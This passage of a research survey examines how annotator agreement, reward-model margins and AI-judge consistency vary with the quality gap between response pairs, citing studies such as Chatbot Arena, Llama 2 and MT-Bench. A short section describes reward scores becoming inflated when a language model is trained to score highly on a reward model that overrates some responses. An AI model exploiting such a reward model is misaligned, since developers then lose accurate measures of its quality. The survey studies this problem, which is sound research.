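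The clearest comparison of two difficulty levels comes from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the website later renamed LMArena. Two graduate students rejudged about 160 votes comparing GPT-4-Turbo with the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and about as many comparing it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They didn't know which model wrote each answer, and they used a search engine to check facts. They agreed with each other 89.8% of the time on the Llama pairs and 79.4% on the GPT-3.5 pairs. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 18 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

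But the website's visitors did not agree with the students more often on the supposedly easier Llama pairs. They matched the two students 72.8% and 77.8% of the time on those pairs, compared with 73.8% and 83.1% on the GPT-3.5 pairs. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the shortfall to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If so, people may miss an otherwise obvious quality gap when they don't check the facts.

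Win rates do not explain the students' higher agreement on the Llama pairs either. On average, the students preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 88% of its comparisons with Llama and 86% of those with GPT-3.5. If every Llama pair had the same quality gap, they would have agreed only about 79% of the time, assuming no ties. They actually agreed 90% of the time, so they must often have agreed on which questions Llama had answered better. This means the gap varied a lot from question to question and sometimes favoured the weaker model.

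The OpenAI comparisons have the same problem. Annotators preferred one baseline model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time, though that model was larger and its sampling less random than in the "easiest" comparisons. Knowing who wrote two responses therefore gives only a rough idea of the quality gap between them.

Meta saw a similar pattern when it tested its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Three annotators judged each comparison on a seven-point scale, and their agreement, corrected for chance using Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models compared. Agreement was near the bottom of that range when the models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and near the top when one model was clearly better. Part of this difference may come from the statistic, because AC2 subtracts less for chance when most judgements favour the same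 model.

Comparisons across studies are much less reliable. Hwang and colleagues list agreement rates from several tests of AI-written research reports. Two tests with three systems had rates of 68% and 84%, one with four had 68.4%, and their own, with six, had 55.0%. More systems probably means more pairs that are close in quality. However, their rate would be 82.9% under the lenient way of counting ties, so the apparent drop in agreement could easily come from the counting rules.

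### Pairs sorted by confidence or preference strength

The other way to sort pairs is by the annotators' own ratings. Stiennon and colleagues set a separate threshold for each annotator because people used OpenAI's nine-point confidence scale differently. They compared each person's choices with the researchers' to find the confidence level above which the two should match 80% of the time on average. That level might be moderate for a cautious annotator but near the end of the scale for a bold one.

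The team used the thresholds to select clearer examples for testing reward models. The thresholds only make sense if more confident choices match the researchers' choices more often, so the team presumably saw agreement rise with confidence. But the paper does not give the match rate at each confidence level. The 80% is an average over all choices above the threshold, so those just above it could match considerably less often.

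When Meta collected training data for Llama 2, it also asked annotators to mark the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta says annotators agreed more when the responses were more distinct, but it doesn't give agreement rates for the four levels.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does give rates by strength, though they describe people's agreement with themselves. In the test described earlier, participants repeated 73.9% of 46 "much better" choices and 58.6% of 29 "slightly better" ones. The standard error of the difference is

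√(0.739 × 0.261/46 + 0.586 × 0.414/29) ≈ 0.112.

The difference is 15.3 points, with a simple 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) of about −7 to +37 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or a very large one. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 75 choices as independent although only ten people made them. A study would need nearly 150 repeated choices of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

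The result is also weak evidence of how often two people would agree. Someone who always prefers short answers will repeat their choices perfectly and still disagree with someone who always prefers long ones. In addition, few of the pairs were close to identical. The researchers generated 100 pairs for each participant and had an AI model select the 15 that differed most substantially because of the participant's personal information.

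A more general problem is that the same annotator chooses a response and rates how strong the preference is. An annotator who misreads a pair and picks the worse response will often find the decision close. Sorting pairs by these ratings therefore separates mistakes from correct choices, as well as close pairs from clear ones.

This can make agreement rise with preference strength even if all pairs are equally difficult. Suppose that every pair has a gap of 1, and that each annotator perceives this gap plus a random error of the kind the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The annotator picks whichever response seems better and calls it "much better" if the perceived gap is more than 2 in either direction, and "slightly better" otherwise. The annotator then picks the better response in 85% of "much better" choices and 68% of "slightly better" choices. A second, equally able annotator agrees with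 66% of the first annotator's "much better" choices and 58% of the "slightly better" ones.

The 8-point rise in this example comes entirely from the first annotator's errors. The same calculation applies to a person who repeats a choice with a fresh error each time, so about half of the 15-point rise in the memory study could occur even if the quality gap were the same.

### Strength ratings from other people

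The solution is to take the strength ratings from people other than the annotator whose choice is being predicted. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with HelpSteer3-Preference, the NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rate each pair from −3 to 3. They excluded one annotator's rating and kept the pair only if the others all preferred the same response. They then averaged the others' ratings and checked whether the excluded annotator also preferred that response.

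The table below shows their results for 7,165 such checks. The last column shows the calculated results if three annotators rated every pair at random, choosing each of the six non-zero ratings equally often, and NVIDIA then removed pairs whose ratings span more than two points.

| Average strength given by the others | Checks | Observed agreement | Agreement with random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
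| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

NVIDIA's filtering guarantees the perfect agreement in the lower two rows. For example, if two ratings are 2, the third would have to be −1 or lower to favour the other response. The three ratings would then span at least three points, and NVIDIA would have removed the pair. The only disagreement that can survive the filtering is a rating of −1 against two ratings of 1 (or the reverse), and all such cases fall in the first row.

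Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% rates do not imply universal agreement, because the team required the remaining annotators to be unanimous. The filtering is a more serious problem, since it would make agreement rise even if the ratings were random. The team also tried measuring agreement on each pair with the same ratings that had determined its overall strength. This gave 100% at every strength, and they rightly did not count it as an independent check.

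Ratings of preference strength do seem to agree with other measurements. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators scored the helpfulness of two responses one after the other. Wang and colleagues later collected direct comparisons of the same pairs for HelpSteer2-Preference, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the overall preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, so direct comparison can reveal smaller differences than separate scores do.

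The correlation would probably be lower for individual annotators, because both sets of figures combine several people's ratings after filtering. For the helpfulness scores, the *HelpSteer2* team's quality checks had raised weighted kappa from 0.465 to 0.706. Preference strength can also depend on more than content. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose "much better" if one answer was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake, or if the two differed greatly in readability and formatting.

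*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), an older study of arguments written by people, collected quality scores for individual arguments before having annotators choose between pairs, so the gap and the choice came from separate judgements. Annotators were more likely to choose the higher-scoring argument when the difference in scores was larger. With a scoring method that gave more weight to reliable annotators, the choice matched the scores for every pair with a difference above 0.75. However, the study discarded pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agreed, so the result shows that scores predict clear majority choices, but not how often two individuals would agree.

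Brocai and Becker (2026) write in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that, to their knowledge, nobody has systematically studied how well disagreement tracks the quality gap. They suggest that annotators could rate how close a pair is, but note that this assumes people can estimate closeness reliably. Applying Khorasani and colleagues' method to unfiltered ratings could test that assumption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released suitable data in *Diverging Preferences*. Their individual labels for MultiPref include whether each preference was slight or significant.

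## Reward margins as a measure of the gap

When response pairs resemble those a reward model was trained on, the model's reward margin can predict fairly well how often people will choose the higher-scoring response. The margin predicts less well how often two people agree, and it can be badly wrong on unfamiliar text or on responses that developers selected for their high scores.

### Calibration

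A reward model is *calibrated* if people choose the response it scores higher at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula gives, with the margin as the quality gap. For example, among all pairs with a margin of 1.5, people should choose the higher-scoring response 82% of the time. If they choose it more often, the reward model is under-confident.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dataset of conversations. They held out about a third of the comparisons, sorted them by margin, and plotted how often the crowdworker had chosen the response with the higher score. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Anthropic had already dropped the comparisons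 with the weakest preferences, so the same margins might overstate how consistently people choose in unfiltered data.

By the agreement formula, two people should agree 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of the time at a margin of 1.5.

This 70% is a minimum, like an agreement rate calculated from a win rate, because calibration only concerns an average over pairs. At a margin of 1.39, if 80% of people prefer the higher-scoring response on every pair, two people agree 68% of the time. But the reward model would be just as well calibrated if everyone preferred the higher-scoring response on half of the pairs and 60% of people did on the other half. Two people would then agree 76% of the time. A reward model whose scores don't reflect details people notice will give the same margin to both kinds of pairs. In the extreme case, a model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly calibrated but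 useless for measuring the quality gap.

More recent tests of calibration have compared margins with benchmark labels. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) used RewardBench 2, in which a reward model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The paper suggests that in mathematics a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it has picked the right answer, because a small error can make an answer completely wrong.

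*WildReward* (2026) found that accuracy rose with the margin on another benchmark, RM-Bench. After the researchers rescaled the margins with two fitted parameters, predicted and actual accuracy differed by an average of 2.76 percentage points. They had not trained the model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so there was no reason to expect its raw margins to fit the formula. *CAMEL* (2026) reports a similar rise for a model that outputs a verdict instead of two scores. It measures confidence as the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verdicts, which is equivalent to a margin under the Bradley–Terry model. However, it shows this relationship on the training examples, where accuracy is usually higher than on new ones.

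The two benchmark tests show whether margins predict which answer the benchmark counts as best, but not how people's votes would split. Testing the predicted agreement rates directly would require several people's votes on each pair, with the pairs sorted by margin.

### Accuracy at each preference strength

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) sorted pairs by how strongly the annotator preferred one response, instead of by the margin. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested both on 1,000 comparisons held out from each weekly batch of data. The table shows how often each model picked the response the annotator had chosen.

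| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs | Safety model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% | 64.6% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% | 52.2% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% | 56.2% |

Both models did little better than guessing on the closest pairs, but far better on the clearest pairs in their own field. The overall figures are low partly because the test sets contained many close pairs. The safety model's average of 64.5% implies that at least 56% of the safety pairs had one of the two weakest ratings. Meta's helpfulness model matched 72.0% of the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 63.2% in Meta's own. One likely reason is that Anthropic had removed the weakest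 preferences.

These accuracies measure how often a reward model matches a person's choice, not how often two people agree. If 75% of people prefer one response, a reward model that picks it will match a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, but two randomly chosen people will agree only 62.5% of the time. Training on many people's choices also averages out much of their individual error. This probably explains why Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

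Applying the agreement formula to the helpfulness model's accuracies gives agreement estimates of 69%, 56%, 52% and 50%, from the strongest rating to the weakest. These estimates could be too low, because the reward model sometimes picks the less popular response. They also depend on which reward model is used. The safety model judged the same helpfulness pairs and was 16 points less accurate on the clearest ones, as the last column of the table shows.

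The estimates could also be too high, because the same annotator supplied the choice and the rating. In the earlier example, where all pairs have the same gap, a perfect reward model would be 17 points more accurate on "much better" choices than on "slightly better" ones, but a second annotator's agreement would rise by only 8 points. Some of the 26-point rise for Meta's helpfulness model may have the same cause. The training method may also have contributed, since Meta trained the model to give wider margins to pairs with stronger ratings, which improved accuracy mainly on the clearer pairs.

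Reward-model accuracy is better evidence about agreement when nobody has sorted the pairs by the voter's own rating. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on human votes between chatbot answers, excluding ties. On 195 coding pairs, one model matched the voter 73.9% of the time and the other 57.3%. The formula converts these accuracies into minimum agreement rates between voters of 61% and 51%. Because both minimums apply to the same pairs, only the higher one is informative. On 120 mathematics pairs, the better model matched 87.5% of votes, which implies that two voters judging independently would agree at least 78% of the time. That is above the usual range for preference data, though with so few pairs the figure could be off by several points.

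### Why better responses are harder to compare

Bai and colleagues also looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold. As they raised the threshold, accuracy fell. They name three causes:

- Telling sophisticated responses apart may require more ability.
- The training data contain few excellent responses to learn from.
- Two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores.

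A shortage of excellent training examples would make the reward model less accurate but would not affect human agreement. Similar scores suggest a narrow quality gap, which should reduce human agreement too. Sophisticated responses would also reduce it if people find them as hard to tell apart as the model does.

Comparing excellent and mediocre pairs with the same margin would help to separate these explanations. If similar scores were the whole cause, accuracy would be the same for both groups. Bai and colleagues later cite their calibration plot as evidence that calibration worsens at high scores, but the plot sorts pairs by the difference between their scores, not by how high both scores are.

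Reward-model accuracy also fell as Anthropic's models improved. The first batch of helpfulness data came mostly from a model without reinforcement learning. For the second batch, the same kind of model usually wrote 16 responses and an early reward model selected the best. The third batch came from models trained with reinforcement learning and updated about once a week. A reward model trained on all three batches matched 74%, 70% and 67% of choices respectively. By the formula, two people would agree at least 62%, 58% and 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues conclude that better responses are harder to distinguish. However, the last batch was also the smallest, with 22,000 comparisons against 44,000 and 52,000, so the reward model may have learned less about it.

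Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from human grades alone in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*. They collected answers from 31 language models to 90 instructions about Korean culture and society. Two annotators graded each answer from 1 to 5, using a scoring guide and a reference answer worth 5. The annotators gave the same grade 52.2% of the time and grades one point apart 30.7% of the time. They agreed most often on the lowest grade and less often as the grades rose. The researchers take this to mean that people readily agree on what is poor but often differ on what is excellent.

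Annotators can agree on grades without agreeing on which response is better, though. If both give two terrible answers a 1, their grades match, but they may still disagree about which answer is less bad. Annotators will also match by chance more often on grades they use often. Low grades may have been common here, because many of the 31 models were small or had little training in Korean.

The study does suggest that a poor answer is easy to recognise beside a good one. Son and colleagues also paired answers graded above 3 with answers graded 2 or below, after discarding any answer on which the annotators' grades differed by two points or more. Four reward models trained on English data picked the better answer in 81 to 90% of these pairs.

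### When the margin misleads

A reward margin depends on both the quality gap and how consistently the annotators chose. If annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time, they pick the better response at most 90% of the time, however obvious the choice, so a calibrated margin cannot exceed 2.2. With more careful annotators, the same pair of responses could have a much larger margin.

Small margins are not always a fault. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that reward models' margins on Anthropic's data clustered around zero, while GPT-4's ratings of preference strength on some of the same data were spread across four levels. They conclude that the reward models lacked confidence and could not separate good responses from bad ones. But their models matched between 59% and 72% of people's choices, and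 a calibrated model would have a typical margin of about 0.4 at 59% accuracy and 0.9 at 72%. Larger margins would have overstated how predictable the choices were. GPT-4's ratings are also on a different scale, so their wider spread does not show that the quality gaps were wide.

Unfamiliar text causes more serious errors. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it scored the better response higher 86% of the time. Its worst mistake was on a question about how a US presidential election works. The better response admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The worse one gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors, and the reward model scored it much higher. Its other confident mistakes were similar. Researchers had written the misleading explanation, whereas the reward model had learned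 only from text written by language models.

Son and colleagues found a similar weakness when they inserted false statements into good Korean answers. They kept 54 altered answers in which all three reviewers recognised the error, so the difference was clear to people who were looking for it. Two reward models scored the accurate original higher in only 43% and 39% of these pairs, although they had scored the better answer higher in about 90% of the ordinary pairs. With 54 pairs, both low results are compatible with guessing.

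On difficult science questions, the four reward models picked the correct solution over an incorrect one in only 9 to 34% of cases. The researchers suggest that the models were too small. But a model that simply could not tell the solutions apart would be right about half the time, so something about the incorrect solutions must have raised their scores.

Even simple text can differ from what a reward model was trained on. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings of 7,350 items, averaging about two words each, with rankings based on people's votes. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29, which means that, ignoring ties, a typical reward model and the human ranking put about 64% of pairs in the same order.

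The margin alone doesn't show whether a reward model was trained on similar data. A margin near zero can mean that people would be evenly split or that the model has no basis for a judgement. The model can also give a large margin when it is wrong or when annotators' preferences diverge. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models that estimate a range for each score, and counts a preference as confident only if the two ranges do not overlap. These ranges represent the model's uncertainty about its own scores, which is separate from disagreement between people.

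Margins also become inflated when developers train a language model to score highly on the reward model. Training favours both good responses and responses that the reward model overrates, and the score does not distinguish between them. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model with one reward model and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This test can miss inflation, because two reward models trained on the same people's judgements may overrate the same responses.

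When crowdworkers compared versions of the trained model, their preferences for the later versions were much weaker than the scores predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used in training. Bai and colleagues also point out that margins may not be additive. If one response scores 2 points higher than a second, and the second scores 2 points higher than a third, adding the margins predicts that people will choose the first over the third 98% of the time. The researchers expect a lower rate, even if both 2-point margins are accurate.

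When Meta developed Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues compared their reward models with a more general one trained on public data and saw no divergence, possibly because they kept updating their models with new data. They also found that reward scores tracked the grades three annotators gave to individual answers on a seven-point scale. They call this good calibration, but it shows only that better answers tended to receive higher scores, not that annotators choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the margin is 1.

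Selecting pairs by their margins causes the same inflation without any further training. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the pair with the largest margin tends to keep pairs on which the reward model has overrated the higher-scoring response or underrated the lower-scoring one. *Less is More* (2025) found that pairs selected by one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another with a similar benchmark score. The best-and-worst pairs that Sun and colleagues selected from ten responses probably have overstated gaps for the same reason. Scoring the selected pairs with a different reward model gives a fairer estimate of the gap, as long as the two models do not make the same mistakes.

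## Whether AI judges show the same pattern

AI judges match people's choices more often when the quality gap is wide, and they reverse their own verdicts less often. Both results need careful interpretation because a judge can agree consistently with people, with itself, or with other judges without doing all three.

### Agreement with people

The best-known evidence comes from MT-Bench in 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models available. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if its verdict changed. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 and a human voter picked the same winner 85% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with 81% for two human voters.

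Excluding ties removes more than a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 and the voters agreed on 66% of 1,343 comparisons. Together, these figures imply that they picked the same winner in about 730 comparisons, both called a tie in about 155, and picked opposite winners in about 130. In the other 330 or so, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. They therefore picked opposite winners about one time in ten, slightly less often than two voters did.

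GPT-4's higher agreement rate does not mean it judged better than people. People agree with the majority more often than with each other, so a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individuals more often than a typical voter does, and as often as any judge could. On MT-Bench, individuals agreed with the majority in 90% of non-tied cases, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the majority includes their own votes. GPT-4's 85% lies between a typical voter's rate and this upper limit.

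When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called the explanation reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. So many of the disagreements may have been over responses of similar quality, though a fluent explanation can also lead people to abandon a correct choice.

Zheng and colleagues plotted how often GPT-4 agreed with human votes for each pair of models. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when their win rates were far apart.

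Part of this rise would occur even if raters ignored the answers. If two raters each independently pick the stronger model as often as it usually wins, they agree at a rate of (1 + d²)/2, where d is the stronger model's win rate minus the weaker model's. This is the earlier agreement formula, rewritten for win rates. A judge that always picks the stronger model matches people even more often, at a rate of (1 + d)/2.

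| Stronger model's win rate | Difference (d) | Both raters follow the win rate | Judge always picks the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 82% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 90.5% | 95% |

These formulas only work if d comes from direct comparisons between the two models, with ties excluded. Zheng and colleagues don't say whose votes they used, or whether they calculated their win-rate difference this way or from each model's average against all opponents. The choice makes a large difference. Averaged over eight kinds of question, GPT-4 won about 64% of its comparisons and LLaMA-13B about 9%. If d were this difference of 0.55, the first formula would give 65%. But GPT-4 probably won nearly every decisive comparison between the two, in which case the correct figure would be close to 100%.

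Near-perfect agreement on badly mismatched models is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could compare individual answers, since always picking the stronger model would produce it too. The 70% agreement on closely matched models is more informative, because that strategy would give only about 50% there. GPT-4's choices must have depended on something in the answers that also influenced people's choices. But the 70% doesn't show that GPT-4 could compare answers of similar quality, because two models with equal win rates can still give answers of very different quality to a particular question.

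For *RMB* (2024), a later benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade responses from 14 language models on a five-point scale. They then paired differently graded responses to the same prompt, but left out pairs whose grades differed by 2.5 points or more to keep the benchmark difficult. Three annotators compared a sample of the pairs, with no ties allowed. GPT-4's labels matched theirs 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

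Those rates would probably have been higher with the widest gaps included. The researchers ran the same check on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, whose harmlessness labels matched the annotators 89.1% of the time. They point out that RewardBench only contrasts refusals with harmful answers, whereas RMB also includes pairs of harmless answers in which one is better. The difference in agreement fits the expected pattern, but it is not a clean test of GPT-4, because the two benchmarks were labeled differently. The sample was also small, only 200 pairs in all.

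### Agreement with itself

Reversing the order of two responses is a simple way to test whether a judge is consistent. Zheng and colleagues did this for GPT-4 on the 80 MT-Bench questions, pairing GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 67.5% of the pairs with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, by far the weakest of the three. When GPT-3.5 had written both answers, GPT-4 was consistent 65% of the time, compared with 46.2% when GPT-3.5 was the judge and 23.8% when Claude-v1 was.

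Most of GPT-4's reversals favoured the answer it saw first, so a small bonus for the first answer may explain them. A judge that gives such a bonus picks whichever answer comes first when the quality gap is smaller than the bonus, so its verdict changes with the order. When the gap is larger, the bonus doesn't affect the verdict. A judge could therefore reverse itself on all the close pairs, and only those, without any randomness.

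A consistent judge can still be wrong. GPT-4 kept its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped on 86% of mathematics pairs, compared with 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. But in a separate test on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When given a reference solution, it did so in 3 of 20.

Brocai and Becker tested six more recent judges on two sets of texts whose quality people had already rated. The first set contained 200 excerpts from English school texts. Teachers had compared these in pairs and picked the one easier for students to understand, and a Bradley–Terry model had converted their choices into scores. The second set contained 200 essays by tenth-grade students about software that detects emotions from faces, which people had graded from 1 to 6. Each judge compared the texts in pairs,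 seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers sorted the pairs by the difference between their human scores and ranked the texts from the judge's verdicts, counting a pair as a tie if swapping the order reversed the verdict.

| Texts | Judge | Same verdict, closest quarter | Same verdict, widest quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School excerpts | GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
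| School excerpts | GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| School excerpts | Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| School excerpts | Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| School excerpts | Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| School excerpts | Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Student essays | GPT-5.4-nano | 74% | 85% | 0.68 |
| Student essays | GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Student essays | Ministral-3-3B | 65% | 94% | 0.73 |
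| Student essays | Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 94% | 0.69 |
| Student essays | Gemma-3-4B | 19% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Student essays | Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 95% | 0.74 |

In both sets, all six judges were more consistent on wide gaps than on narrow ones. Many of the closest essay pairs had identical human grades, but the pattern holds without them. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, kept its verdict on 73% of the pairs whose grades differed by one point and 84% of those that differed by two or more.

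Brocai and Becker's results suggest that reversals on close pairs are more systematic than the authors' explanation, which is that they are expected noise because the Bradley–Terry model makes a close comparison nearly a coin flip. If the reversals were random, about half would favour the text shown first. For GPT-5.4-mini, 97% did so on the school excerpts and only 3% on the essays, so its reversals strongly favoured the first text on one task and the second on the other. The four Ministral and Gemma judges also ran without any randomness, so repeating a comparison in the same order would not have revealed their reversals. Each pair has to be shown in both orders for the errors to cancel out.

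### Consistency and the human ranking

Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school excerpts overall, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69. Each excerpt appears in many comparisons, so even a usually undecided judge can produce a rough ranking from the few clear ones.

Judges that were more consistent on the quarter of pairs with the widest quality gaps tended to recover the human ranking better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the 12 combinations of judge and text set. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on the quarter with the narrowest gaps, and neither was statistically significant. Brocai and Becker conclude that developers should not reject a judge for reversing itself often across all pairs.

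The result for wide gaps seems fairly robust. It holds within each set of texts, and the correlation is still about 0.85 without Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent judge. The result for close pairs is much less clear. The overall correlation is low, but the separate correlations are about 0.03 for the school excerpts and 0.83 for the essays. Both figures are very uncertain because each set has only six judges, but the difference between them makes it premature to conclude that consistency on close pairs is uninformative.

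A judge's consistency on wide gaps also partly measures its agreement with people, because the researchers used human scores to decide which gaps were wide. A judge that reverses itself on such a pair probably treats two texts as similar that people scored far apart. A developer without human scores would not know which pairs to check.

Brocai and Becker explain mathematically why close pairs should matter less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of the two possible verdicts are σ(gap) and σ(−gap), and

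log σ(gap) − log σ(−gap) = gap.

Reversing a verdict therefore changes the evidence by the size of the gap. At a gap of 0.1, the expected verdict is only 1.1 times as likely as the opposite one, so a reversal is only weak evidence of an error. At a gap of 3, the expected verdict is 20 times as likely, so a reversal strongly suggests an error.

The effect on a ranking is similar. If a judge swaps two neighbouring texts in a ranking of 200, the rank correlation with the correct order hardly changes. Swapping the texts ranked 10th and 190th lowers the correlation by about 0.05.

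To isolate this effect, Brocai and Becker simulated judges that differed only in where they disagreed with people. They drew each item's strength from a bell curve and generated one human verdict per pair using Bradley–Terry probabilities. Every simulated judge matched exactly 60% of those verdicts. Some judges spread their disagreements evenly over all pairs, while others concentrated them on pairs with wide gaps in strength. The rankings became much less accurate as the disagreements shifted toward wide gaps. Agreement rates alone therefore aren't enough to determine which of two judges would produce the better ranking.

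The simulation probably exaggerates the problem for good judges. In its most extreme case, a judge contradicts people mainly on the clearest pairs, which a competent judge would rarely do. The rankings differed less when the researchers had judges guess on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing, and also when they raised the agreement rate above 60%.

The researchers' experiments with real judges have a similar limit. They chose small models because larger ones judged these texts so well that there was little left to compare. They expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve, or when the aim is to rank several leading models of similar quality. Results on school texts may also not apply to chatbot answers, for which the researchers knew of no dataset with a reliable human score for each response.

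### Items that divide people

AI judges can appear to outperform people on difficult comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people to compare AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person chose the more persuasive argument in 10 pairs from a pool of 50. Two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, while GPT-5-mini matched the majority choice on 72.0% of the pairs.

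The 56% and 72% are not comparable, because the first is agreement between two individuals and the second is GPT-5-mini's agreement with the majority of nearly 60 people. By the agreement formula, if two people agree 56% of the time, a typical person matches the majority up to 67% of the time. GPT-5-mini's 72% is only slightly higher, and with 50 pairs its margin of error is about 12 points either way. If people were split by the same margin on every pair, GPT-5-mini would match a randomly chosen person about 58% of the time, barely above the 56% for another person.

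Bamberger and colleagues also used a test that leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge match everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person 84.1% of the time, but this figure includes ties, so it overstates the judge's advantage. If the test compares them pair by pair, an ordinary person in the judge's place would score about 78%, because two people make the same choice 56% of the time, which counts as a tie, and the one being tested sides with the majority in half of the remaining 44%.

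Selecting items because people disagreed about them causes a more serious problem. Suppose three people choose between responses by flipping coins, and researchers keep only the pairs on which the first two disagree. Those two now agree 0% of the time, while the third agrees with each of them 50% of the time. The third person appears to understand the group better than its own members do, even though all three flipped coins. An AI judge in the third person's place would have the same false advantage.

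In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real data. They reanalysed human ratings of 1,163 summaries of computer code, 400 messages describing code changes, and 124 code samples. People had rated these items one at a time, so the study grouped them by how much the raters agreed and did not compare pairs or measure quality gaps.

On summaries where all three raters gave different scores for how well the content was covered, the raters' chance-corrected agreement was close to zero. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median score was 0.45 for Java code and 0.41 for Python, an apparent lead of 0.43 over the raters' agreement with each other in both languages. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. The human had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for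 Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was only 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage is therefore not evidence of better judgment.

An AI judge can also seem to outperform human raters because it is compared with their median while they are compared with one another. When raters disagreed about how well a message explained the reason for a code change, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while individual raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. But a person's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.57. The remaining difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant, and it fell to 0.03 when separate groups of raters selected and scored the messages.

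Selection also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because if researchers keep only items on which all the raters agree, human agreement is perfect by construction and any outsider will look worse. He and colleagues checked this for the messages by having five raters select the items and testing the sixth. The sixth rater's agreement with the others was 0.93 for how well a message described the change and 0.76 for how well it explained the reason. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than the sixth rater on both, so selection does not explain its whole shortfall.

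GPT-4-turbo generally agreed more with the human raters when they agreed with each other. For content coverage, its agreement with their median score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 on the Java summaries and from 0.41 to 0.68 on the Python ones. Agreement also rose steadily for conciseness and fluency, except for the conciseness of Python summaries, where it was 0.01 when all three raters differed, 0.29 when two agreed, and only 0.18 when all three agreed. This may be because chance-corrected agreement can be low when nearly every item has the same score, even if the judge is usually right.

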